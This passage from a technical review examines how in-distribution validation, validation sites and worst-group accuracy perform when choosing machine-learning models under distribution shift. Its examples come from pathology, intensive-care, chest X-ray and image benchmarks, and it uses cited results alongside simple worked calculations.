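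The ten original networks had similar accuracy in-distribution but different accuracy at the test hospital. Among the ERM models built on any one network, the retraining seed made little difference. The number of epochs mattered more, and in nearly all cases the epoch counts that gave higher in-distribution accuracy gave lower accuracy at the test hospital. The in-distribution differences were so small that some of these patterns were visible only in enlarged plots.

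With the more varied models, it was easier to see that test-hospital accuracy first rose and then fell as in-distribution accuracy increased. This pattern was clearer for some of the ten networks than for others.

Teney and colleagues identify the cause as misspecification, which corresponds to the structural conflict described earlier. They prove that adding a spurious feature to a linear model can reduce in-distribution error and increase error elsewhere if the feature's reliability changes enough.

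A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, reproduces the rise and fall. Suppose a stable feature predicts a quantity y with an error variance of 1 in every domain. A spurious feature equals y plus independent noise, with variance 1 in the training domains and 5 in the target domain. If the model puts weight w on the spurious feature and 1 − w on the stable prediction, its mean squared errors are

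in-distribution error = (1 − w)² + w²

target error = (1 − w)² + 5w².

| Weight on the spurious feature | In-distribution error | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/6 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

Both errors fall up to a weight of 1/6. From there to 0.5, the in-distribution error keeps falling while the target error rises. Such a conflict can also produce near-ties. Between weights of 0.4 and 0.5, the in-distribution error falls by only 0.02 while the target error rises by 0.34. In-distribution validation can barely distinguish these two models, and any difference it detects would lead to choosing the one with the higher target error.

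### Discarding the evidence

An earlier large study by Wenzel and colleagues found no such trade-off on any dataset. Teney and colleagues attribute this to the choice of models. When they kept only their ERM models trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the decline disappeared. The remaining models formed a vertical line, with similar in-distribution accuracy and widely different accuracy at the test hospital, as Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

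The same problem affects any study that keeps only the models with the best in-distribution scores. Such a study cannot reveal an inverse relation, because it discards the models that might do worse in-distribution and better elsewhere. Teney and colleagues criticise one comparison of network designs for using training-domain validation in this way. They also cite a benchmark that showed no correlation between scores on familiar and unfamiliar domains, although every method tested scored 98–99% in-distribution. DomainBed's oracle selection is less open to this criticism because it scores all 20 settings on the target, but it also leaves out earlier checkpoints.

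This argument shows only that earlier studies could have missed inverse relations. Teney and colleagues say the frequency of such relations is hard to estimate. Using standard training methods and ten seeds, they found inverse relations, to different extents, on four of five further datasets. The trade-off was clear when models sorted scientific abstracts from a later period by subject. On yearbook portraits from different periods, in-distribution and shifted accuracy mostly rose together, with a small trade-off among the best models. On hospital readmissions, selecting models on shifted data gave at most a marginal advantage.

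For developers, the Camelyon17 result is more relevant to deciding when to stop training than to choosing a seed, because the inverse relation appeared across epochs within one network. The most varied models came from a method tuned to produce a wide range of in-distribution accuracies, and ordinary training would rarely produce them. The trade-off is also not a fixed limit of the task, since Teney and colleagues note that methods which build in more knowledge of the task exceed both the best in-distribution accuracy and the best test-hospital accuracy among their own models.

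### Accuracy on the line

On many other datasets, in-distribution accuracy predicts accuracy on shifted data very well. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's in-distribution accuracy against its shifted accuracy. After a probit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the points often lay close to a straight line.

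R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains, was 0.997 between two versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, and 0.984 for the *WILDS* satellite images. For wildlife photographs from new camera traps, it was 0.881 among pretrained models but only 0.536 among models trained from scratch.

On CIFAR-10, changing the hyperparameters or the length of training moved models along the linear trend instead of away from it, so in-distribution validation is a good way to choose both. Miller and colleagues suggest that developers could focus on a single metric where such a trend holds. Teney and colleagues object that a developer cannot know in advance whether a new task will follow the trend.

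A strong trend across architectures can still leave ties within one architecture unresolved. The trend is strong partly because the models range from poor to excellent, whereas runs that differ only in their seed cover a tiny part of that range. Let k be the standard deviation of in-distribution scores among the candidates divided by the standard deviation among all models. If the scatter around the line is the same everywhere, the correlation among the candidates is

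r = √(R²k² / (R²k² + 1 − R²)).

If R² is 0.984, as for the satellite images, and in-distribution scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across all models and 0.2 points across seeds, then k = 0.02, and r falls from 0.99 across all models to about 0.15 across seeds. If the standard deviation among the candidates were 1 point, r would be about 0.62.

The scatter that remains may also be small enough to ignore. If accuracy on the satellite images had a standard deviation of 10 points across all models, an R² of 0.984 would mean a standard deviation of about 1.3 points around the line. Part of that would be sampling noise, and part would be differences between architectures, which are the same for all seeds of one architecture. When runs tie on such a dataset, the developer's choice between them makes little difference to accuracy.

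Camelyon17 is one of the exceptions Miller and colleagues report. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% at the test hospital. The range remained wide when they averaged each model over ten training runs, so chance in training is not the only cause. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation between in-distribution and test-hospital accuracy. Strong data augmentation reduced the variation considerably but did not remove it.

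Similarity among patches from the same slide or hospital may also contribute to the spread between runs. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by replacing varied images with many altered copies of a few. Doing this to the test set increased the variation between models much more than doing it to the training set. If Camelyon17 works the same way, some of the spread at the test hospital comes from having only ten slides, and more slides might rank the runs differently.

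Their theory helps to explain when a line appears. In a simple model with two classes, it appears if the shift moves the data in a random direction unrelated to what the classifiers learned, or scales all the noise equally. The line can break down if the shift changes the pattern of variation among the features. This agreed with an experiment that added noise to CIFAR-10 images, where R² was 0.44 when the noise was the same in every direction and 0.93 when it had the same covariance as the images.

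Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data, together with nuisance features (features irrelevant to the label), can also turn the correlation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy negative. They also prove a lower bound on the shifted error of a linear classifier under these conditions.

### Can benchmarks with a strong trend test for spurious features?

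If models relied on features that mislead them elsewhere, one would expect higher in-distribution accuracy to go with lower accuracy on shifted data. Instead, the two often rise together along a straight line, which could mean that harmful spurious features are rare. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the benchmarks are at fault, because most of them lack the shifts that would make such features harmful.

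They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and find that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. A related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, explains that one such condition is for the non-causal correlation with the label to reverse in the new domain or become sufficiently weak relative to noise. Colored MNIST meets this condition by design because the correlation reverses in its new domain.

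Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. They recommend building benchmarks around natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the usual associations in the data. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen disputes the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

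This criticism also applies to experiments that compare selection rules. If the model that does best in-distribution also does best on the target, training-domain validation will look adequate and a shifted validation set can add little. A small gap between selection rules on such a benchmark does not show that the gap would be small on one where spurious correlations reverse.

However, a missing line does not prove that a harmful shift in spurious features is present, even though such a shift removes the line. On Camelyon17, underspecification or the small number of test slides could also scatter the points. The decline that Teney and colleagues found across epochs is more specific evidence of a conflict.

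In a follow-up, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) partly revise the claim that benchmarks lack harmful shifts. They argue that averaging can hide such shifts. Their method, OODSelect, searches the shifted test data for subsets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. They found coherent subsets of this kind in widely used benchmarks, some containing more than half of the test set.

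In a hypothetical example, one model beats another by 4 points on 60% of the target examples and loses by 3 points on the other 40%. It is 1.2 points better on average, so a developer who sees only the average will choose it without knowing where it does worse. Because OODSelect looks for subsets with an inverse relation, it could find some by chance. The evidence is strongest where the relation also holds for models not used in the search. The follow-up has the same first author as the original paper, so it extends the argument but does not test it independently.

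## Intensive-care and chest X-ray models: when a validation site helps and when it does not

On Camelyon17, choosing models using validation data from a fourth hospital seemed to improve accuracy at a fifth. Whether this works elsewhere depends on how the validation site relates to the target site. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues compared selection rules on intensive-care records and chest X-rays, both as collected and with artificial shifts added. Selecting models on the validation site's data helped greatly under one artificial shift but did not help on the unaltered data.

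### The sites and the search

The intensive-care records come from eICU, a database covering more than 200 US hospitals. The models use data from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. The X-rays come from four public collections. One set of models detects eight conditions at once, and another detects only pneumonia.

| Data | Site | Role | Cases | Died or had pneumonia |
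|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | Midwest | Training | 10,985 | 9.43% |
| Intensive care | West | Training | 4,527 | 14.42% |
| Intensive care | Northeast | Training | 2,495 | 13.19% |
| Intensive care | Region not recorded | Validation | 1,846 | 12.68% |
| Intensive care | South | Test | 10,827 | 11.74% |
| X-rays | MIMIC-CXR | Training | 249,995 | 7.37% |
| X-rays | CheXpert | Training | 191,229 | 2.45% |
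| X-rays | Chest-Xray8 | Validation | 112,120 | 1.28% |
| X-rays | PadChest | Test | 99,934 | 4.90% |

PadChest comes from Spain, and the other three X-ray collections come from the United States. The team chose PadChest as the test site partly because models had transferred to it worst in earlier work.

They compared ERM with seven alternatives. Three of these, GroupDRO, IRM and CORAL, also appeared in DomainBed. Of the other four, VREx and RVP penalise differences in error between training sites, IGA aligns the sites' gradients, and MLDG uses meta-learning. For each method, they tried ten random settings, kept the model with the best AUROC on the validation data, and repeated the whole search five times. The candidates therefore differed in their settings as well as their seeds, and many were probably not tied.

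### A feature that reverses at the test site

One artificial shift, CorrLabel, adds a binary feature to each intensive-care record. The team copies the outcome into this feature, then flips it with a probability that depends on the site. In the three training regions this probability is β − 0.1, β and β + 0.1, so with β = 0.1 the feature matches the outcome for 100%, 90% and 80% of patients. At the validation site the flip probability is 0.5, so the feature carries no information about the outcome. At the test site it is 0.9, so the feature is wrong for 90% of patients.

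Under training-domain validation, ERM's test AUROC was 0.305, far below the 0.5 of random guessing. The best of the seven alternatives, IGA, reached 0.400. Selecting the ERM model at the validation site instead raised its AUROC to 0.678. Changing the selection data thus improved AUROC by 0.373, about four times the 0.095 gained from the best change of algorithm.

A simplified model shows why the validation site worked so well. Suppose a model adds a clinical score to w times the false feature. The clinical score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 among both the patients who die and those who survive, and has an AUROC of 0.87 by itself. With flip probability p, the combined AUROC is

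(1 − p)² Φ((d + w)/√2) + 2p(1 − p) Φ(d/√2) + p² Φ((d − w)/√2),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function and d = 1.59 is the distance between the average clinical scores of the two groups. The three terms cover pairs of patients in which the feature favours the right patient, neither patient or the wrong one.

| Weight w on the false feature | Training (p = 0.1) | Validation (p = 0.5) | Test (p = 0.9) |
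|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 2.76 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.33 |

The last weight is the best possible one for the training data, and its test AUROC of 0.33 is close to the 0.305 that ERM scored. Training-domain validation ranks the three models in the reverse of their order at the test site. Scores at the validation site are much too high, but they rank the models correctly, which is enough for selection.

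Selection could not completely remove the problem. Without the added feature, ERM scored 0.879 or 0.871, depending on the selection rule. With it, the best score under either rule was 0.733, from IRM selected at the validation site. The feature was very useful in the training data, so the searches probably produced few models that did not use it.

The benefit also disappeared as the false feature became less informative in training. With β = 0.3, selecting runs on the validation site raised ERM's AUROC only from 0.694 to 0.697. With β = 0.5, the AUROC was 0.865 under both selection rules, because the feature was then nearly random in the training regions too and using it would have improved the models' training predictions little.

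A second artificial shift, CorrNoise, adds noise to an existing feature, the patient's weight on admission. In the training regions, the noise tends to be higher for patients who die. At the validation site it is unrelated to the outcome, and at the test site it tends to be lower for patients who die. In one of the strongest versions of this shift, selecting models on data from the validation site raised ERM's AUROC from 0.209 to 0.492, which is still no better than guessing.

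Under a weaker version of this shift, making the training regions differ more from one another raised ERM's score from 0.388 to 0.556 with training-domain validation alone. Zhang and colleagues explain that training then penalizes reliance on the false feature more. More varied training sites can thus reduce the need for a separate validation site.

### The same change on unaltered data

Using the validation site to select training runs slightly lowered ERM's mean AUROC on the original X-rays. The table gives means over the five searches, with standard deviations in brackets.

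| Task | Training-domain validation | Validation site |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays, eight conditions | 0.862 (0.007) | 0.845 (0.014) |
| X-rays, pneumonia only | 0.718 (0.053) | 0.697 (0.046) |
| Intensive care | 0.879 (0.015) | 0.871 (0.020) |

The spreads overlap in every row. If the searches under the two rules were independent, the difference would be about 2.4 standard errors for the eight conditions and 0.7 for pneumonia, so a small real loss is possible on the first task. Across eight methods and three tasks, selection at the validation site gave a lower mean in 19 of 24 comparisons.

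The main difference from CorrLabel is that Zhang and colleagues built CorrLabel's validation site to lie between the training and test sites, and they say its success was to be expected for this reason. Chest-Xray8 was not chosen to lie between the two American training collections and PadChest, the Spanish test collection. Its share of pneumonia cases is outside the range of the two training collections, while PadChest's is within it. That share does not directly affect AUROC, but it suggests that Chest-Xray8 may not be intermediate between the training collections and PadChest.

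Another explanation for the intensive-care result is that the South was probably not shifted at all. ERM scored 0.879 there without using any southern patients, while a model trained only on southern patients scored 0.852. If so, validation data from the training regions already resembled the test data. The validation site had only about 234 deaths, which gives an AUROC near 0.87 a standard error of about 0.015. Many of the methods differ by about that much, so selection on that site was noisy.

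A model trained on PadChest scored 0.894 on the eight conditions and 0.841 on pneumonia, well above ERM under either selection rule, so the X-ray shift was real. But this gap comes from different training data. The team did not select models on PadChest, so the experiment does not show whether the searches contained better candidates that both rules missed.

A further X-ray experiment suggests that it may not be enough for a validation site to fall between the training and test sites on one known relationship. The team removed images so that pneumonia was far more common in men than in women in the training data (20% against 2% in MIMIC-CXR), slightly more common in men at the validation site (7% against 4%), and equally common in both sexes at the test site. When the models were not given the patient's sex, selection at the validation site lowered ERM's mean from 0.640 to 0.624 but raised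 the mean for five of the eight methods. The collections still differed in other ways, which may have affected the ranking as much as the difference the team introduced.

### Measuring how close a site is

Zhang and colleagues advise developers to select models on the site, or combination of sites, most similar to where the model will be used. This requires a way to measure similarity. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, compared patients from six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. They studied calibration, meaning how closely the predicted risks of the cancer returning match the actual rates.

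The study used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much two hospitals differed in patient characteristics and outcomes. This divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Models tended to be worse calibrated at hospitals that diverged more from the training hospital, with a rank correlation of 0.614 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.738 for those who also had chemotherapy. A good result at one outside hospital may therefore mean only that it resembles the training hospital, which would make the result weak evidence of how the model will perform at a third.

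For a hospital choosing among published models, the same team proposes a simpler measure, the difference between the hospital's average outcome and the average where each model was developed. This difference had a rank correlation of 0.803 with calibration error for surgery alone and 0.737 for surgery with chemotherapy. But calibration depends directly on how common the outcome is, so the measure may be much less useful for choosing the model that best ranks patients by risk. The comparisons also reuse the same six hospitals, so the evidence is weaker than the number of hospital pairs suggests.

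Larger shifts can also change which training method looks worthwhile. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, used records of 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases on three continents. Their method adds a penalty to the usual squared error:

(γ − 1) × Σₑ nₑ × (mean error at site e)²,

where nₑ is the number of patients at site e and γ sets the strength. The errors keep their signs, so the penalty discourages a model from predicting too high at one site and too low at another. It improved performance most on the databases least like the training data, which included a Chinese children's hospital. A test site like the South in eICU would probably not have revealed this benefit.

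Londschien and colleagues also find that the best use of labelled patients from the target hospital depends on how many there are. With very few, using the outside model unchanged works best. With more, refitting that model works best, and with plenty, training on local data alone does. A hospital that reserves its labels for choosing among outside models cannot use them for refitting.

### Choosing a setting and choosing a kind of model

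Missing the best setting lowered performance only slightly in *Medical Image Segmentation*, for which Kutlusan and Li trained models to outline bowel polyps, breast lesions and skin lesions. They chose every setting on validation data from the training source and did not use the outside test sets for any decision. They scored models by Dice, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and an expert's, where 1 is perfect.

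In five of their six searches, the setting chosen using validation data was not the best for at least one outside test set, but the losses were small where the paper gives them. One polyp model scored 0.009 lower on one outside set with the chosen learning rate than with the best one, and the corresponding loss for skin lesions was 0.008. Repeating one run with the same seed changed its score on outside data by up to 0.013, so neither loss can be distinguished from ordinary variation between runs.

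It is also easy to fail on at least one test set. If validation picked the best setting for a given test set 70% of the time, and the results were independent, it would miss on at least one of three sets about 66% of the time. On average across the outside sets, the learning rate chosen for polyps scored 0.757, against 0.744 for the next best, and the choice for skin lesions scored only 0.002 below the best.

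The breast search shows a different problem. Letting the model adapt more weights raised its validation score by 0.046 but changed its scores on both outside sets by less than 0.005. The validation gain was therefore misleading, although relying on it did not lead to a much worse model.

The choice of model type mattered much more. Kutlusan and Li compared DINOv2, a network pretrained on 142 million ordinary images, with two versions of U-Net, a standard medical design, trained from scratch. On polyp images from the training source, DINOv2 and the plain U-Net scored almost the same, at 0.878 and 0.880. On outside polyp images, DINOv2 scored 0.778 and the plain U-Net 0.737. DINOv2 led on all eight outside test sets across the three tasks, although one set duplicates images from another.

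For breast lesions, in-distribution validation would have led to the wrong choice. The table gives Dice scores.

| Model | Validation from the training source | Outside set BrEaST | Outside set BUS-UCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.803 | 0.713 | 0.705 |
| Plain U-Net | 0.818 | 0.655 | 0.632 |
| Residual U-Net | 0.824 | 0.646 | 0.598 |

The three models rank in the same order on both outside sets, the reverse of their order on the validation set. A developer who had selected on either outside set would have chosen the best model for the other. These are single runs, and the validation split has only 54 images, but DINOv2's leads on the outside sets are several times the 0.013 difference seen between repeated runs. A validation site would have helped here because one kind of model had a consistent advantage across sites.

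### Accuracy that carries over and fairness that does not

A model that stays accurate at a new hospital can still become less fair there. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, a set of X-rays from a Boston hospital. They trained one model for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and sex and race together), six training methods, twelve settings and three seeds. They then tested the models on five other X-ray collections.

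The fairness gap here is the difference between two patient groups in the rate of the more harmful error. That error is missing a disease the patient has or, for the label "No Finding", declaring an ill patient healthy. In Boston, some gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points.

Models with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere, for every combination of task and grouping. The fairness gap was much less predictable. Its correlation between Boston and the other collections ranged from 0.98, for fluid around the lungs by age, to −0.50, for collapsed lung by sex and race. Five of the 16 combinations had a negative correlation, and three more had a positive correlation below 0.5. The fairest model in Boston could therefore be one of the less fair models elsewhere.

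On Stanford X-rays, a model trained on Stanford's CheXpert dataset misclassified ill women and ill men as healthy at rates only 0.1 percentage points apart. On the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, so the gap grew to 0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.2 points. A fairness check at Stanford could not have detected this increase.

### Choosing for fairness without outside data

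Yang and colleagues looked for a selection rule that needs only Boston data. They first kept the models whose validation AUROC was within 5% of the best ERM model's. From these they chose one model by each of eight criteria, such as the smallest fairness gap in Boston. They compared each chosen model's fairness gap on outside data with that of an oracle, the model that was fairest on the outside data. They averaged the results over 42 combinations of outside collection, task and patient grouping.

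The best criteria measured how much information about the patient a model's internal features contained. The team froze the features and trained a simple classifier to predict, for example, the patient's race from them. Models whose features gave the least accurate predictions had a smaller average gap on outside data than models chosen for the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, DANN, which trains the network to encode less about the patient's group, came closest to the oracle.

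A plausible reason is that a model can have a small gap in Boston because several effects cancel there, and they may not cancel at another hospital. A model that encodes little about a patient's group is less able to treat groups differently at any hospital. In Boston, stronger encoding was correlated with larger gaps, with coefficients from 0.59 to 0.82 in the five examples the paper reports.

The reported p-value for the first comparison, 9.6 × 10⁻⁹⁴, greatly overstates the strength of the evidence. A rank-sum test of 42 results against 42 others cannot give a value below about 6 × 10⁻²⁵, even if the two groups do not overlap. The team probably applied the test to its 1,000 bootstrap samples (random resamplings of the same data), and drawing more samples can make such a p-value smaller. The 42 combinations also share five collections and one pool of models. The result supports the criterion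 on these data, but it is much weaker evidence that the criterion would work at a sixth hospital.

The team also set the threshold for a positive diagnosis separately for each dataset, which requires labels from that dataset. A hospital without labels would have to keep the original threshold, and its fairness gap could differ.

The criterion can also remove information that a model should use, such as sex, which is a real cause of differences in breast cancer risk. A model that ignores it may be less accurate. Fairness in error rates can also conflict with calibration. For the "No Finding" label, models with smaller gaps in error rates between groups had larger gaps in calibration, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.85.

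*MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark by Zong, Yang and Hospedales, reviews how earlier papers on fairness methods chose their models and finds that the selection rules differ too much for the methods to be compared directly. Some papers report the whole trade-off between fairness and accuracy, while others do not state a selection rule.

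## Validation sets that reveal subgroups

A developer with no data from another site can look for differences between tied models by dividing the in-distribution validation set into groups, as the stratified stress tests and the X-ray fairness checks did. These sets often include a few examples that go against a spurious correlation, and a model's accuracy on those examples shows how much it relies on that correlation. Two image benchmarks, Waterbirds and CelebA, are the standard tests of this idea.

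### Birds on the wrong background

In Waterbirds, a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the model must recognise blond hair, which is much rarer among the men than the women. Each combination of a class and an attribute, such as a waterbird on land, is a group.

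The Waterbirds counts below come from *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2026), and the CelebA counts come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). The last column gives ERM's test accuracy as measured in *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021).

| Group | Training images | Share | ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
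| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |
| Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% | 95.1% |
| Man, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% | 99.3% |
| Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 89.1% |
| Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 47.2% |

Weighted by these shares, ERM's average accuracy is 97.3% on Waterbirds and 95.6% on CelebA, even though it misclassifies more than half of the blond men in CelebA. Misclassifying all of them would lower the CelebA average by only another 0.4 points.

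### What a tie on the average can hide

Suppose a rare group makes up 5% of the validation data, about the share of Waterbirds images with the wrong background. A model that scores g on this group and c on everything else has an average accuracy of

0.95c + 0.05g.

A one-point gain on the common examples therefore offsets a 19-point loss on the rare ones. Two invented models show the effect.

| Model | Common examples | Rare group | Average |
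|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.5% | 85% | 95.0% |
| B | 97.1% | 55% | 95.0% |

Real models with similar average accuracy can differ even more in worst-group accuracy. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, a 2025 paper on training with small subsets, one model trained on a random 5% of Waterbirds and another on a group-balanced subset of the same size. Their average accuracies were 95.3% and 95.6%, but their worst-group accuracies were 40.5% and 88.6%.

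Scoring the rare group separately reveals the difference, but the score is noisier because a validation set of 1,000 examples contains only 50 from that group. If the two models' errors are independent, the difference between A and B on those 50 has a standard error of about 8.7 points. A 10-point gap could easily be chance, though a 30-point gap would be clear.

### Selecting by the average or by the worst group

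Idrissi and colleagues measured how much the choice of score matters on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset called MNLI earlier, negation words are correlated with contradictions. In CivilComments, where the task is to flag toxic comments, mentions of some demographic groups are correlated with toxicity.

The comparison included ERM, GroupDRO and Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains one model briefly and then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. The other four methods balance the data, either by discarding examples until all classes or groups are the same size or by sampling the small ones more often. Each method was run five times with each of 50 random settings per dataset.

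The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four datasets. The third column shows results when the settings and epoch are chosen by worst-group validation accuracy, and the fourth shows results when they are chosen by average validation accuracy.

| Method | Group labels in training | Selection by worst group | Selection by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5 | 57.9 |
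| JTT | No | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Reweighted classes | No | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Subsampled classes | No | 69.6 | 45.2 |
| Reweighted groups | Yes | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Subsampled groups | Yes | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Selecting by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowers scores by 10.4 to 24.4 points. It also changes the ranking of methods. JTT drops from just above ERM to 3.5 points below it, and group subsampling overtakes GroupDRO. ERM selected by worst-group accuracy beats every method selected by average accuracy, including those that used group labels throughout training. This supports the team's conclusion that group labels matter most for model selection.

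Simple balancing did nearly as well as the specialised methods. Subsampling groups averaged 1.7 points below GroupDRO across the four datasets, entirely because of MultiNLI, where GroupDRO beat all other methods by at least 8.4 points. On the other three datasets, subsampling groups averaged 82.2% and GroupDRO 81.3%, even though subsampling leaves only 224 training images on Waterbirds, 56 from each of four groups. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI, where only about 7% of the examples contain the negation words.

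Much of the benefit of worst-group selection comes from choosing when to stop training and how strongly to regularise. For most of these methods, worst-group accuracy peaks early and then declines. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for group subsampling and by 6.5 to 12 points for the other methods. The experiment is therefore better evidence about choosing settings and checkpoints than about choosing between seeds.

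### Worst-class accuracy as a substitute

Worst-class accuracy, a model's accuracy on the class where it does worst, needs only ordinary labels. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested it as a replacement for worst-group accuracy. They trained more than 10,000 models, using 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays. They varied whether group labels were available for both training and validation, for validation only, or for neither. When validation had no group labels, selecting models by worst-class accuracy lowered average worst-group accuracy by less than two points.

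On six of the datasets, they also compared checkpoint-selection rules against an oracle that picks the checkpoint with the best worst-group test accuracy. The table shows how many points each rule lost relative to the oracle. CheXpert is the Stanford X-ray collection.

| Selection rule | Six-dataset average | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Accuracy averaged over classes | 2.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
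| Smallest accuracy gap between classes | 2.7 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| AUROC | 8.4 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 | 18.6 | 30.9 |

Worst-class accuracy probably works because the worst group often belongs to the rarer class. By the CelebA figures above, ERM is about 87% accurate on blond people and 97% on everyone else. A model that predicts "blond" more often is more accurate on blond people, and usually on blond men too.

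But men make up only 5.7% of the blond class, so, as in the earlier worked example, two models with the same accuracy on that class can still differ greatly on blond men. Worst-class accuracy would also reveal little in Colored MNIST, where colour misleads the model equally in both classes.

Selecting for the worst group can also produce more false alarms. *Change is Hard* reports a negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct). In CelebA, non-blond men outnumber blond men 48 to 1. ERM's accuracies imply that about 58% of the men it labels blond are blond. If another model were right about 80% of blond men and 95% of non-blond men (invented figures), that share would fall to 25%. In medical diagnosis, such a model would miss fewer patients in the rare group but raise many more false alarms.

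### Is this oracle selection?

Several methods that train without group labels still need them for validation. When Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues tuned JTT by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Validating with group labels remains common. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects every method's checkpoint by worst-group accuracy, even for methods designed to work without group labels.

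Tuning with group labels resembles oracle selection, which Yu and colleagues treat as a leak of test information. An oracle's labels come from the target, however, whereas these validation examples need not. The difference matters less if the target contains the same groups in different proportions. If group i makes up a share βᵢ of the target and the model's accuracy on it is aᵢ, then

target accuracy = Σ βᵢaᵢ ≥ the lowest aᵢ.

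If a shift changes only the proportions of the groups, accuracy on the shifted data can't fall below accuracy on the worst group. A developer who knows the accuracy on every group therefore knows this minimum without knowing the new proportions. Choosing the training run with the highest worst-group accuracy raises the minimum, which gives a method tuned with group labels a large advantage over one tuned without them.

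Critics also doubt that developers can get the group labels. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) cites cost, biased annotators and privacy as obstacles. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) adds that the developer must already know which groups matter. A model tuned to avoid one known shortcut may still rely on another.

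Group labels also cannot help with a group that has no validation examples. Tsirigotis and colleagues trained models to recognise the shapes of coloured objects, leaving some combinations of shape and colour out of both training and validation. With half of the combinations present, GroupDRO scored 46.0% despite having group labels, and ERM scored 47.7%. Both results are close to what a model would score if it recognised only the combinations it was trained on.

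The main argument for using group labels in validation is that it is practical to label a small set. In *Just Train Twice*, JTT scored 86.7% on Waterbirds with the full validation set, 86.9% with 119 examples, and 76.0% with half as many. On CelebA, it scored 82.2% with 993 examples. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses group labels for 15% of CelebA's validation set, or about 3,000 portraits, and divides them between tuning and training a model to predict the attribute.

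These totals can hide how few examples determine the choice. If blond men are as rare in CelebA's validation set as in its training set, 993 portraits include only eight or nine, so one mistake changes the group's accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. Such a set can rule out settings that fail badly but cannot reliably rank settings that perform almost equally well. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), a shortage of rare examples in one CelebA experiment led to the choice of a model that did worse on the test data.

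Giving every training method the same group labels makes the comparison fair, but a developer who lacks those labels cannot use the resulting scores to predict what accuracy they will get. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues acknowledge that their approach requires the developer to know about the spurious correlation and define the groups.

### Selection without group labels

Tsirigotis and colleagues instead infer the groups. They train a deliberately biased classifier and divide the validation data by true class and the classifier's prediction. For example, a waterbird that the classifier labels a landbird is probably pictured on land. They then choose the model with the highest accuracy on its worst inferred group. Their method reached worst-group accuracies of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA.

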